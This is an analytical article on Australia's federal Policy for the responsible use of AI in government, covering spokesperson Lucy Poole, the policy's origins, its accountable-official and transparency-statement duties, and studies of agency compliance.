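# Lucy Poole and Australia's Policy for the responsible use of AI in government

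## Why the government wrote a policy for its own use of AI (to August 2024)

The *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* sets rules for how most Australian federal agencies adopt AI, govern it and disclose their use of it. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which advises on and sets digital policy across the federal government, wrote the policy and oversees it. Version 1.1 took effect on 1 September 2024 and was the first binding policy of its kind for the Australian Public Service (APS), the federal civil service. Version 2.0 replaced it on 15 December 2025. Lucy Poole, the DTA executive for strategy, planning and performance, has been the policy's main spokesperson.

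### Poole's role and the policy's reach

Poole was already at the agency in 2019, when GovInsider published *Lucy Poole, Head of Government Digital Experience, Digital Transformation Agency, Australia*, an interview about designing services around the main events in people's lives. Her official biography, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Lucy Poole, Deputy Chief Executive Officer, Strategy, Planning and Performance*, lists earlier senior posts at the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) and the Australian Public Service Commission, as well as work in state government, the private sector and the UK civil service.

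Poole was a general manager at the Digital Transformation Agency when the policy came out, and the agency's *Organisational structure* (2025) of 12 March 2025 still lists that title. The *Organisational structure* (2025) of 30 July lists Poole as deputy chief executive officer. The head of the neighbouring division changed title in the same way between the two charts, so this looks more like a renaming than a promotion. The *Organisational structure* (2026) of 5 May 2026 shows Poole still in the post, with the agency's AI Branch in Poole's division.

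The policy binds non-corporate Commonwealth entities but only encourages corporate ones to comply. A non-corporate entity, such as the Department of Home Affairs, is legally part of the Commonwealth, while a corporate entity has its own legal personality. *Artificial intelligence in the public sector*, a chapter of a Parliament of Australia committee report, gives the national science agency CSIRO as an example of a corporate entity that both researches and builds AI.

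The policy also exempts the defence portfolio and the national intelligence community. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *2024-25 Budget Estimates Briefing Pack* (2024), prepared for a Senate hearing that May, the exemption followed "extensive collaboration", and the exempt bodies may adopt all or part of the policy where that would not compromise national security. Brookes pointed out in *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability* that the exemption covers dozens of entities, many of them likely to use AI in high-risk ways.

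### From guidance to a binding policy

Australia already had an AI Ethics Framework, published in November 2019 to guide businesses and governments. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, public servants could paste government material into a free website, which made their use of AI a more pressing question. On 21 July 2023 the DTA and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources issued interim guidance on publicly available generative AI tools, which produce text or images on request. The guidance pointed staff to their existing duties under privacy law, security rules and the APS code of conduct, and encouraged each agency to write its own policy.

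The Digital Transformation Agency's *Briefing Pack 2023-24 Additional Estimates Hearing* (2024) sets out two "golden rules" that were added in a November 2023 update. Staff should be able to explain, justify and take ownership of their advice and decisions. They should also assume that anything they type into a public tool could become public, so they should not enter anything classified, personal or otherwise sensitive.

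Meanwhile the government was consulting on what rules the whole economy needed for safe and responsible AI. The consultation ran from 1 June to 4 August 2023, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources counted over 500 submissions, more than a fifth of them from individuals. In the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024), ministers accepted that existing laws probably do not prevent harm from AI before it occurs. They promised to consider mandatory safeguards for high-risk settings and to leave low-risk uses largely alone. Submissions had also urged the government to set an example in its own use of AI. For the public service, the government cited a body already working on policies, standards and guidance.

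The DTA and the industry department set up the AI in Government Taskforce on 7 August 2023 and led it together, with staff on loan from 11 agencies. It worked on risk and governance, uses and adoption, sourcing and infrastructure, and training. Late in 2023 the DTA asked vendors, on the taskforce's behalf, what generative AI services they offered, and 86 replied, 44 of them Australian. The DTA concluded, among other things, that methods for controlling and auditing AI were changing so quickly that agencies might struggle to keep up with good practice.

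The largest practical exercise of the period was a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, a generative AI assistant built into Word, Teams and other office programs. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 16 November 2023, and it ran from 1 January to 30 June 2024. The DTA coordinated the trial with support from the taskforce. The Digital Transformation Agency (2024) reported that over 7,600 staff in more than 60 agencies took part. The DTA's reasons for using Copilot were that the government already had a purchasing agreement with Microsoft and that staff already knew the programs.

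Information Age called the trial controversial. Part of the dispute was over procurement. The chief executive of Trellis Data told a public hearing in May 2024 that the trial's announcement had led a department to cancel a contract with the company. The Digital Transformation Agency wrote in its May briefing that it could find no evidence for this claim. It also kept the trial's total cost confidential.

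In the evaluation, 69 per cent of survey respondents agreed that Copilot made them faster and 61 per cent that it improved their work. Both figures are self-reported, and only one in three participants used the tool daily. The evaluators also found that generative AI could worsen weaknesses in data security and information management, and that staff were unsure when to disclose that they had used it. The DTA released the evaluation in October 2024, after the policy had taken effect.

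Individual agencies ran their own tests. The corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, compared summaries written by people and by a large language model of 50 public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry, and scored them blind. The model's summaries missed nuance and context and included incorrect and irrelevant material. The result is weak evidence about current models. The DTA cited it in its May briefing as a reason to test each model on each specific task.

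By then the DTA was developing a mandatory policy. The 2024–25 Budget gave it no additional money for its safe and responsible AI work, which it was to do with existing APS resources. In June 2024 the federal, state and territory governments released a national framework for AI assurance, the process of checking that a system works as intended and meets the relevant standards. The taskforce ended on 30 June, and ministers released the policy on 15 August.

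### The argument from trust

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) set out its reasons in the introduction to its *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2024). It wrote that public trust in AI, and in government's use of it, is low, and that this "acts as a handbrake on adoption". Agencies differ in how prepared they are to manage AI, and the technology is changing fast enough to bring further risks without quick action. Government therefore has "an elevated level of responsibility" and should meet a higher standard of ethical behaviour. The public also expects government to be an exemplar, and the DTA presented the policy as a first step towards becoming one.

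The introduction cites the government's consultations for its claim that trust is low, but gives no figures. PM&C's *How might artificial intelligence affect the trustworthiness of public service delivery?*, a research briefing from the same period, gives figures from several surveys. In one, by the University of Queensland and KPMG, 44 per cent of Australians believed AI's benefits outweigh its risks, and 35 per cent thought laws and other safeguards were adequate. In another, by the national privacy regulator, 43 per cent named AI's use of their personal information as one of the biggest privacy risks they face.

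The figures on government's own use of AI are more mixed. Some 61 per cent of people trusted Australian public services in general. Trust in government to use AI responsibly was highest, at 42 per cent, when the purpose was to deliver services faster. Distrust was highest, at 34 per cent, for personalised advice or services. Trust can fairly be called low, but much of this reflects indecision, as more than a third of respondents neither trusted nor distrusted government, or were unsure. That is unsurprising, since 57 per cent of people reported slight or no knowledge of AI.

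The claim that public distrust acts as a handbrake on AI adoption has weaker support. It comes from the interim response, but the passage quoted in Campbell (2024), *ADM+S research cited in Australian Government’s Interim Response*, is about adoption by business. The DTA applied it to adoption in general, in a policy about government. There is little sign that public distrust was holding agencies back. In the Parliament of Australia report, 24 of the 40 public bodies that answered the committee's questions about emerging technologies were using generative AI. The obstacles the Copilot evaluators found were internal, such as weak information management, poor prompt-writing skills and unclear legal duties.

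PM&C made a better version of the argument, which was that if agencies use AI badly, the public may reject later uses, including good ones. Its example was Robodebt, an automated scheme that used a flawed method to calculate social security debts and imposed them on recipients at scale. Robodebt did not use AI, but PM&C judged that the distinction would not matter to most people.

The evidence for uneven readiness is stronger. Seven of the 40 bodies that answered the committee had blocked or restricted public generative AI tools, and eight had developed some or all of their AI in-house. The Community and Public Sector Union told the committee that nobody had a clear picture of AI use across the APS. Brookes reported that dozens of federal AI projects were under way in 2023 with little regard for governance frameworks.

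The argument for a higher standard needs more than low trust, which might equally justify a publicity campaign. It also needs the premises that people cannot take their tax or welfare affairs to a competitor and that one official error can affect a great many of them at once. With these added, the conclusion is reasonable even if the handbrake claim is wrong.

The policy's two main duties for agencies were to name an accountable official, who answers for carrying out the policy, and to publish an AI transparency statement, a public page on how the agency uses and governs AI. PM&C's evidence gives some reason to expect these duties to help build trust. About two in three Australians said transparency about how and when government uses AI was very important to their trust. Trust was also higher among people who knew more about AI. Of those with slight knowledge, 37 per cent trusted government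 to use AI for faster services, compared with 54 per cent of those with moderate knowledge and 70 per cent of those who said they knew it very well.

This evidence doesn't show that publishing a transparency statement online raises trust, since people can value transparency without ever reading one. The link between knowledge and trust also doesn't prove that informing people changes their minds, because people who know more about AI may differ in other ways. Younger people, for instance, reported both more knowledge and more trust. PM&C found little public awareness of Australia's existing frameworks and concluded that frameworks build trustworthiness only if government explains them clearly to the community.

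*Public attitudes towards AI assurance*, a British study by Thinks Strategy and Insight, found something similar. Participants did not need to know how an application had been checked if it felt low-risk, such as unlocking a phone with one's face. If it felt high-risk, such as a self-driving car, knowing about the checks did not settle their concerns, and many wanted to see other people use it first. These consumer products are only loosely comparable to public services, but the findings suggest that disclosure may build the least trust in high-stakes uses.

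The case for named officials is even more indirect. At the launch, Poole described them as points of contact within and between agencies, who would gather information and bring their agency into cross-government work. Most citizens will never deal with one, so if the officials raise public trust, it will probably be because agencies run their AI better and make fewer visible mistakes. PM&C distinguishes trust, an attitude people hold, from trustworthiness, a quality of the organisation. The two duties could plausibly make agencies more trustworthy and give journalists, researchers and parliamentary committees something to check, but they were always less likely to change public trust quickly.

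### The launch

In *Responsible choices* (2024), the Digital Transformation Agency's launch announcement, Poole said the policy would ensure that the government "demonstrates leadership in embracing AI to benefit Australians". She also said that safe, ethical and responsible use was "how we will meet community expectations and build public trust".

The last reason came from the taskforce, which Poole called "crucial in demonstrating that we need a centralised approach" if government wanted to reduce risks and increase trust. This is the most specific of the three reasons, and it fits what happened in 2023, when the guidance left each agency to write its own policy. It also suited the DTA, which had co-led the taskforce and would now oversee the policy.

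The ministers put more weight on productivity. *New Policy for the Use of AI in Government* (Gallagher and Husic, 2024) presented the policy as a way to gain AI's benefits with guardrails in place. Katy Gallagher, the minister for finance and the public service, gave two examples of AI already in use. The tax office was using it to transcribe calls to its call centre and look for trends in what callers raised, and an app from the agriculture department and CSIRO was helping to identify pests. The policy's rules bind the department but not CSIRO.

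The Australian Information Industry Association, which represents technology companies, had been calling for government to set an example, and it welcomed the policy the next day (AIIA, 2024). It argued that many of the most sensitive uses of AI are in government agencies. It also said it believed that accountable officials would increase public trust, but offered no evidence for that. Its chief executive, Simon Bush, liked that the policy placed obligations on agencies "so they can't avoid the guardrails".

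Ed Husic, the minister for industry and science, called the policy "a first step in the journey" towards making the government a world leader in safe and responsible use. He said it sat alongside measures for the whole economy, including mandatory guardrails. The guardrails did not yet exist, and Brookes noted at the launch that Husic had announced no progress in the work of the experts appointed six months earlier to develop options. Gould and O’Brien (2024) observed in *How can government use AI responsibly?* that the industry department's paper on mandatory guardrails came out at about the time the policy took effect, together with a voluntary safety standard for business.

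## What the September 2024 policy required

Version 1.1 placed few obligations on agencies. iTnews, in *Gov agencies have six months to disclose how they use AI*, counted only two, to appoint an accountable official and to publish a transparency statement. The official also had to tell the DTA about new high-risk uses of AI. The rest of the policy was advice of varying strength.

### Aims and headings

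The Digital Transformation Agency gave the policy three aims. The APS was to embrace AI's benefits by using it confidently, safely and responsibly. It was also to strengthen public trust through better transparency, governance and risk assurance, and to adapt as the technology and policy environment changed.

The policy groups its principles and requirements under three headings. "Enable and prepare" covers clear accountability for AI, so that agencies can use it safely to improve their productivity, decisions and services. "Engage responsibly" covers protecting the public through safeguards proportionate to the risk and openness about how an agency uses AI. "Evolve and integrate" covers continuing review of AI uses and channels for feedback across government.

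The policy's headings resemble its aims but do not match them. Naming an accountable official is a governance measure that serves the aim of public trust, but the policy lists it under "enable and prepare". The yearly review of a transparency statement helps an agency adapt, but it is listed under "engage responsibly", which leaves "evolve and integrate" with no mandatory requirement. An agency had to describe publicly how it monitored its AI systems, but the policy did not specify how often it should check them or what it should do if one performed badly.

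Gould and O'Brien treated the headings as successive phases of implementation and warned that the main danger was that agencies would "set and forget" responsible use. The deadlines do not really support this reading, since staff training under "enable and prepare" and the transparency statement under "engage responsibly" had the same six-month target. The warning was good, because it concerned the part of the policy that imposed no obligations.

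The headings also added another set of terms to the several already in use. In *Joint Parliamentary Committee of Public Accounts and Audit Inquiry into Public Sector*, a submission from a national research centre on automated decision-making, Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and colleagues (2024) objected that the three-part scheme matched none of the government's other AI frameworks, including the 2019 ethics principles, the national assurance framework and the proposed mandatory guardrails. The DTA had said that the policy would complement existing frameworks and not duplicate them. That may be true of its duties, but officials still had to translate between several sets of terms.

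### What counted as AI

The policy uses the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) definition of AI. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can affect physical or virtual environments. The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit, and systems differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment.

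Inference, the OECD's term for this working out, separates AI from software that only applies rules a person has written down. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for AI transparency statements* (2024) accordingly notes that some automated decision-making is not AI.

Weatherall and colleagues argued that government should not draw the line there, because automation can affect people's rights in similar ways with or without AI. They give the example of a tool that scores jobseekers by their risk of long-term unemployment. The original tool used a formula from ordinary statistical regression. Its replacement, as Weatherall and colleagues understand it, uses machine learning for the same purpose. A jobseeker has the same interest in a fair score either way, but only the newer tool is clearly AI under the policy. The policy would not have covered Robodebt, which did not use AI.

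This is a gap, though an AI policy was perhaps not the place to close it. The royal commission into Robodebt had recommended that the Commonwealth clarify the law on automated administrative decisions, which the DTA could not do by policy. The definition was also broad enough to cover tools that staff might not think of as AI, such as the speech recognition that Services Australia, the welfare and payments agency, had used for more than five years to route calls.

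### Who had to comply

The policy bound non-corporate Commonwealth entities, except those it exempted, and encouraged corporate entities to apply it. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) counted 94 agencies subject to the transparency standard in March 2026.

The exemption for defence and intelligence covered some intelligence bodies entirely, such as the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation and the Australian Signals Directorate. For the Australian Federal Police, the Department of Home Affairs and the financial intelligence agency AUSTRAC, it covered only their intelligence role and functions. Home Affairs therefore had to account for its use of AI in visa processing, for instance. Information Age's March 2025 report *Government agencies fail AI transparency test* calls the federal police an exempt agency, which is too broad given the policy's wording.

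The distinction between corporate and non-corporate entities is based on legal form, which is a poor guide to risk. For example, the policy only encouraged the National Disability Insurance Agency, which runs the national scheme that funds disability support, to comply. The agency's decisions can affect a person's daily life more than those of many small agencies that had to comply.

### Duties, recommendations and deadlines

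The policy used "must" for mandatory requirements and described other measures as either "strongly recommended" or ones that agencies "should consider".

| Element | Force | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Name one or more accountable officials | Mandatory | Within 90 days, by 30 November 2024 |
| Publish an AI transparency statement | Mandatory | Within six months, by 28 February 2025, with a review at least once a year |
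| Report new high-risk uses to the DTA | Mandatory, as part of the accountable official's role | When the agency identifies one |
| Train all staff in AI fundamentals | Strongly recommended | Within six months |
| Give further training to staff who buy, develop or deploy AI | Strongly recommended | None |
| Find out where the agency uses AI and develop an internal register | To be considered | None |
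| Join the pilot of the government's AI assurance framework | To be considered | None |

Agencies did not have to disclose every use of AI, although some early press coverage said they did. Government News, in *AI disclosure becomes mandatory for APS*, reported that agencies would have to disclose "all use" of AI, and Information Age, in *Government agencies to outline AI use*, described a duty to document all AI usage publicly. Agencies also did not have to compile a complete list internally, since the internal register was only something to consider.

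### The accountable official

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s *Standard for accountable officials* (2024) makes accountable officials responsible for their agency's implementation of the policy, for notifying the DTA of new high-risk uses, and for acting as their agency's contact for AI coordination across government. They must also keep up with changes to the requirements, and they or a delegate must take part in cross-government forums.

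Agencies could give the role to one person or to the chair of a committee, or split it among several people, such as the chief information officer and the chief data officer. The official could come from a business or policy area instead of a technical one, but needed enough authority and influence to get the policy carried out. The standard suggested further activities, including writing an implementation plan, reviewing it regularly and strongly encouraging staff training, but left these to the official's judgement.

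Under the standard, accountable officials are responsible for implementing the policy, but not for their agency's AI use cases unless the agency gives them that responsibility too. For example, if a fraud-detection system wrongly flagged thousands of people, version 1.1 would not by itself have made the accountable official responsible for it.

Poole's remarks at the launch fit this narrower role, describing a coordinator more than a person who approves or stops uses of AI. Poole said the DTA wanted each official to be "the primary point of partnership and cooperation" within the agency and with other agencies, and to connect the right internal areas to their responsibilities under the policy. Poole also said cross-government forums would continue to support a coordinated introduction of AI and track emerging issues.

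A coordinator can still be useful. When Weatherall and colleagues tried to map automated systems across the New South Wales public sector, they found it extremely difficult to identify the right people to ask, even with high-level government support. They could not tell whether agencies had anyone whose job was to identify new systems. Version 1.1 partly addressed this problem by requiring each federal agency to send the DTA its coordinator's name and contact details, and to update them when someone new took the role.

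But this flexibility had drawbacks. Weatherall and colleagues pointed out that an agency could have many accountable officials, which would make it harder to see who was answerable for what. Gould and O’Brien were more concerned about which part of an agency would hold the role. They warned that agencies may leave strategic decisions to whoever seems to understand the technology, and that if nobody in the agency understands it, outside vendors can end up making those decisions. The standard's reference to business and policy areas suggests that the DTA saw this risk, but the standard did not require agencies to consider anyone other than their technology executives.

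### The transparency statement

The DTA published the standard for transparency statements shortly after the policy's launch. Each statement had to cover at least:

- why the agency uses AI or is considering it
- which types of use apply to the agency, and in which areas of its work
- the kinds of use in which the public may deal directly with AI, or feel a significant effect from it, without a human intermediary
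- how the agency monitors the effectiveness of the systems it has deployed
- its compliance with applicable laws and regulations
- its efforts to identify negative impacts and protect the public from them
- its compliance with each requirement of the policy
- the date of the latest update.

Agencies had to publish the statement on their public website, give a contact email address and send a link to the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA). The DTA recommended linking to the statement from a site-wide menu, as agencies often do with privacy policies. Agencies had to review the statement yearly and also update it when they significantly changed their approach to AI or when anything else materially affected its accuracy.

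Poole stressed that statements "must use clear, plain language and avoid technical jargon". The standard required this and linked the requirement to the government's style manual, but it did not require agencies to list or describe individual use cases. In March 2025, Poole confirmed to Information Age that agencies only had to provide "an overview of their intended AI use".

The classification system shows how general that overview could be. It has four types of use, called usage patterns: decision-making and administrative action, analytics, workplace productivity, and image processing. It also has six domains: service delivery, compliance and fraud detection, law enforcement and security, policy and legal work, science, and corporate functions. Agencies had to list the patterns and domains that applied to them, but the standard did not require them to say which pattern went with which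 domain. If an agency listed decision-making and workplace productivity as its patterns, and service delivery and corporate functions as its domains, a reader could not tell whether AI was helping to decide claims from the public or leave requests from staff.

The patterns are also broad. The standard's examples of image processing are facial recognition at the border and pest identification in cargo, which raise very different concerns.

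The rule on AI that affects people without a human intermediary narrows this gap, but it misses much of how agencies use AI. Weatherall and colleagues found that government mostly uses AI before the final decision, for example to choose which cases an officer should examine. Because a person still decides, the agency need not classify the use under that rule, even if the officer nearly always follows the system's suggestion. The researchers also found many systems that could technically run without human involvement. An agency could remove the human step without buying anything or changing the system, and outsiders could not see the change. Under the standard, the agency should update its statement if such a change made it materially inaccurate, but the agency itself would have to notice and make that judgement.

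The standard's stated purposes were to build public trust and to make it easier to understand and compare how agencies adopt AI. It gave readers a common format and a place to send questions, both of which were new. But readers could compare agencies only by broad category, and someone worried about a particular system would often learn nothing about it.

### The risk matrix and the duty to report

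The policy included a matrix to help agencies assess the risk of a use case. An agency would rate how likely a harm was and how serious it would be, and the matrix combined the two ratings into an overall risk level.

An agency might want to use AI to select benefit claims for closer checking, with its main worry being that the system will wrongly delay some payments. If the agency rates such delays as "possible" and their consequences as "moderate", the matrix gives a medium risk. If it rates the consequences as "major" instead, the risk is high. Two careful officials could easily disagree about whether a delayed payment is a moderate or a major harm, and this would affect whether the agency had to notify the DTA, because the policy required notice of a new high-risk use but not of a medium-risk one.

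Brookes said the combinations that counted as high ranged from moderate consequences that were almost certain to severe consequences that were unlikely. Severe consequences that were "rare", the lowest level of likelihood, were rated just below high. An agency that followed the matrix would therefore not have had to report a use that could do severe harm if it judged that harm to be "rare".

The policy required agencies to report, but not to use the matrix. The Digital Transformation Agency suggested the matrix as a way to approach an assessment and let agencies decide which risks to assess for. An agency that considered only security and cost would have complied, as would one that considered privacy, discrimination and errors in payments.

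There is a reasonable case for this freedom, since a weather bureau and a welfare agency face different risks. Gould and O'Brien argued that general risk categories are of limited use, and that an agency has to understand the risks of a specific system in the setting where it uses it. But a short list of harms that every agency had to consider would have made the notices more comparable, and agencies could still have added their own.

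A notice had to give the type of AI, its intended application, the agency's reasons for rating it high-risk and any sensitivities. Officials sent it by email. The DTA wanted the notices so it could keep an overview of high-risk uses across government and develop ways to reduce the risks. Under the standard, reporting was not meant to stop an agency from going ahead, and the agency did not need the DTA's approval. That made the duty weak as a safeguard, but it probably also made agencies more willing to report, since an honest high rating had few consequences for them.

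The standard required a notice for new high-risk uses, and for existing uses that an agency re-assessed as high-risk. But it set no deadline for re-assessing existing systems, so a risky system from before September 2024 could go unreported as long as its agency did not re-assess it. Weatherall and colleagues were therefore nearly right to criticise the duty for covering new high-risk uses but not existing ones.

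### What the light design gained and gave up

The policy's small set of duties was quick to introduce and required little of agencies. Ministers released the policy only about two weeks before it took effect, and the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) had no additional money for its work on safe and responsible AI. A small agency with little AI could comply by naming an existing executive and writing a short web page. A compulsory risk assessment for every use would have needed a tested method, trained staff and reviewers, and in September 2024 the government was still piloting its assurance framework. Waiting for that work would have left agencies with only guidance for longer. The DTA also intended the policy to change as the technology and the wider rules developed.

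The main weakness was that the mandatory requirements depended on voluntary steps. An agency had to report a new high-risk use once it had identified one, but did not have to use any particular method to find such uses. It also had to publish the categories of AI it used, but was only encouraged to review its individual uses before choosing those categories. A well-run agency would do this work anyway, but one that did not know where its staff were using AI could publish an incomplete statement in good faith, and neither the DTA nor the public could easily tell.

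Weatherall and colleagues called the policy "extraordinarily limited in what it requires" and compared it with stronger rules elsewhere. Canada required structured risk assessments for automated decisions. The United States required federal agencies to contribute to a public inventory of AI uses, which then held 710 entries. New South Wales had an assessment framework with mandatory considerations. The United States is the most useful comparison because it shows that a large government could publish individual uses, not just categories. In New South Wales, however, the state's ombudsman noted that many of the automated systems the researchers had found fell outside the framework's definitions and criteria, so stricter rules can still leave many systems uncovered.

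The researchers suggested that the policy was weak because no federal body had both the power and the willingness to impose more. The Canadian directive rests on specific treasury powers and the American rules on the president's authority over the executive, whereas the DTA is an advisory agency that cannot tell other agencies how to use AI. This helps explain why the two standards set no penalty for an agency that missed a deadline or published a poor statement. It explains the small number of duties less convincingly, because the DTA was able to make accountable officials and transparency statements mandatory, and it added further requirements in its December 2025 revision (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025). Caution about cost and readiness seems at least as likely a reason.

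The parliamentary audit committee took up the criticism in its February 2025 report. Campbell (2025) noted in *ADM+S Submission cited in new Parliament report on the Use and Governance* that the report cited the researchers' submission throughout. The committee called for a government working group to consider mandatory rules for AI across the public sector, including compulsory training and clear thresholds for AI's involvement in decisions (Parliament of Australia, *List of recommendations*). The group was also to consider who should enforce any rules and how to ensure compliance.

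## How agencies complied, and what outside researchers found

### The missed deadline

Almost 40 per cent of the nearly 100 agencies required to publish an AI transparency statement missed the deadline of 28 February 2025, according to *Dozens of agencies miss major AI transparency deadline* in InnovationAus, a technology news site. Information Age counted 55 that had published on time. Agencies had had six months to complete a fairly small task. Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026) later found, in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, that the median statement was 498 words long.

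Poole told Information Age that the statements would help "build public trust". Justin Warren, a technology consultant and critic of Robodebt, replied that too few agencies wanted to do the work of earning it. The outlet's best example was the Department of Home Affairs, which uses AI to predict risks in its visa programs. The department had not made clear whether AI was among the tools it uses to prioritise a backlog of migration decisions that depend on a person's character. Documents already released under freedom of information law were more specific, confirming that the department uses AI to look for signs of fraud in papers supporting visa applications.

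### Finding the statements

The most detailed outside check, *AI Transparency in Practice* (Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair, 2026), came a year after the deadline. It examined whether agencies had published their statements, whether an ordinary person could find them, and whether they were informative. All three authors work at the research centre whose 2024 submission called the policy extremely limited.

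The researchers started in August 2025 and found no public list of the agencies that had to comply. They also found no central collection of statements, although every agency had to send the DTA a link to its own. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which regulates privacy and freedom of information, gave them a list of 224 federal bodies and offices, and they matched 198 of these to websites.

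The researchers wrote a program that ran repeated Google searches of government sites for pages with "transparency statement" in the title. It extracted the text of 29 statements, and a refined version that collected links instead of text returned 110 results. They also went through the bodies' websites one at a time, first with a program and then by hand, which produced 101 links. They considered this second method more reliable.

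*Most Australian government agencies aren’t transparent about how they use AI* (Bello y Villarino, Sinclair and Weatherall, October 2025) reported early results that only 29 of 224 agencies had easily identifiable statements and that the 101 links amounted to a compliance rate of around 45 per cent. Both figures make the agencies look worse than the evidence supports. The 29 appears to be the number of texts the program extracted, and the full study attributes the shortfall mainly to technical causes, such as PDF files and pages that load in stages. The 45 per cent counts every body on the list, including many that the policy only encouraged to publish, as the article acknowledged.

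There is better evidence that the statements were hard to find. Very few agencies had followed the DTA's recommendation to link to theirs from a site-wide menu. The researchers could not find the Bureau of Meteorology's statement in October, by program or by hand, and found it in November only after the bureau had launched a new website.

### Which agencies had to publish

The article prompted the DTA to contact the researchers, and on 6 November 2025 it gave them a list of 92 entities. The researchers understood that these were all the entities the DTA considered bound by the policy, and that the DTA's position was that all 92 had complied. Adding statements from this list brought the researchers' total to 110 statements, some of which were voluntary.

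Weatherall and colleagues compared the DTA's list with their own. They found statements from 23 bodies that were not on the DTA's list, and thought most of these bodies should have been. They also identified 30 bodies that were potentially within the policy's scope but for which they could find no statement.

The answer depends largely on legal form, since the policy bound only non-corporate entities. The Department of Finance keeps the official record in its *List of Commonwealth entities and companies* (2025) and the shorter *Flipchart of PGPA Act Commonwealth entities and companies* (2026). Checking the 53 bodies against that record gives the following result.

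| Legal status | No statement found | Statement found, but not on the DTA's list |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate entity, so only encouraged to publish | 17 | 14 |
| Not listed as a separate entity | 12 | 7 |
| Non-corporate, but in the exempt defence portfolio | 0 | 1 |
| Non-corporate and bound by the policy | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 23 |

The 30 therefore include only one clear case of a bound agency without a statement the researchers could find, the Net Zero Economy Authority. The 17 corporate entities include the Reserve Bank, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority, the Australian Human Rights Commission and the Australian Renewable Energy Agency, which the researchers gave as an example of a body that should be bound. The 12 without a separate listing are mostly small offices and tribunals, such as the Takeovers Panel and the Gene Technology Regulator. A larger agency's statement may cover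 some of them, a possibility the researchers allowed for in other cases.

The researchers had qualified their claim with "potentially", and their centre, ADM+S, acknowledged in *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) that the DTA considered the 30 out of scope. The DTA was right about the corporate entities, but excluding them can leave important uses of AI outside the policy. In early 2025 the National Disability Insurance Agency, one of the 17, sought technology to predict people's support needs and told suppliers they could propose AI, according to Information Age.

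The DTA's list also had errors. It recorded a transparency statement for the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, which stopped operating in June 2014. According to the Department of Finance, the agency still existed in law in May 2025 because Parliament had not abolished it, which may be why it was listed. The researchers found no statement or website for it. The list also omitted the Net Zero Economy Authority and the Australian Skills Quality Authority, a non-corporate regulator that had published a statement.

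These mistakes are few, and publication was probably close to complete by late 2025, but some statements were late. The Royal Australian Mint's statement is dated 6 March 2025. The Australian National Audit Office's is dated 21 July, though that could be the date of an update.

Pan and colleagues had the same problem with scope. In November 2025 they looked at 174 entities they considered eligible, and found 101 statements and 72 entities without one. The Department of Finance counts only 104 non-corporate entities in the whole Commonwealth, including defence and intelligence bodies, which means many of the 72 cannot have been bound by the policy.

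### What the statements contained

One member of Weatherall's team read and coded all 110 statements. Fourteen agencies wrote that they did not use AI. In another five cases, the researchers could not tell whether the agency used it. The Office of the eSafety Commissioner, for instance, wrote that it "may employ AI across various corporate and enabling functions", which could describe current practice or a plan.

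Some of the 14 denials of AI use may be wrong. In its *AI transparency in Government leaderboard*, the law firm Mallesons described an agency that reported using no AI although its website had a text-to-speech function. Mallesons thought some agencies were reading "AI" to mean only generative AI, a narrower definition than the policy's. Pan and colleagues found that only 41 per cent of statements defined the term, so readers often cannot check which definition an agency used.

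Eleven agencies, eight of which were using AI, did not record in their statements whether they had appointed an accountable official. They may still have told the DTA whom they had appointed, but the omission was non-compliant because a statement had to cover compliance with each of the policy's requirements. Seven more agencies reported an appointment but gave no role or contact details. They may well have complied, since the standard did not require agencies to identify the official.

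Fourteen agencies wrote nothing about human oversight, including seven that were using AI. Another 19 repeated or closely paraphrased the standard's own wording on the subject. The Treasury, for example, ruled out AI that the public might "directly interact with or be significantly impacted by without human intervention". This answers the standard's question, but it fits at least three different situations:

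- The public has no direct contact with the Treasury's AI.
- The AI affects people, but not significantly.
- People deal with the AI or feel significant effects from it, but a member of staff is involved.

Weatherall and colleagues put more blame for this on the standard than on the Treasury, because the standard had combined separate questions. They recommended that agencies report separately on whether the public interacts with their AI, whether it significantly affects people, and whether it makes any decisions without a human. This change would take little effort and would make the 19 evasive answers much harder to give.

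Other statements were vague in ways that better questions might not fix. The Australian Federal Police described "exploring opportunities to enrich data", which the researchers noted could mean removing noise from a recording or predicting who might offend. The agriculture department gave a long list of uses so general that they could apply to almost any office. Several agencies promised details after their trials, although the standard made no exception for trials. By contrast, IP Australia, which registers patents and trade marks, described a fully automated tool that checks trade marks and deals directly with the public. The researchers found specific examples like this the most useful part of the statements.

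How informative a statement seems also depends on what the reader wants to know. Mallesons ranked the tax office among the best agencies, partly because its statement explained how its models prompt taxpayers to check figures that look unusual compared with those of similar people. Information Age criticised the same statement as too broad, given that the office was running or developing 43 AI models. A few good examples can give a general idea of how the office uses AI, but they do little to help a taxpayer who wants to know whether a model selected their return for checking.

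The two academic studies seem to disagree about monitoring. Pan and colleagues found monitoring measures in 92 per cent of statements, while Weatherall and colleagues wrote that very few set out how the agency monitors or evaluates its AI. Pan's team probably counted any passage on the subject, however little detail it gave. They also noted that agencies generally say a human is in the loop without explaining how the review works or how often staff overrule the system.

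Pan's team also tested whether the statements used the plain language that Poole had stressed at the launch. By a standard readability formula, the median statement required a college reading level, about the same as the privacy policies of popular apps. The team then had an AI model, GPT-5, score each statement against four points from the government's style manual. None passed the point on simple words, though that test was harsh, since it counted "assess" and "prepare" as bureaucratic. Other public documents from government websites scored only slightly better, so the problem is mostly how Australian agencies write in general.

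Swift (2025), in *APS AI Tracker*, found that many agencies had adopted the DTA's model statement almost wholesale, changing details such as names and systems. This broke no rule. A common template makes it easier to check that a statement covers every topic, but readers can learn very little about any one agency from wording that dozens share.

### The central list and the latest counts

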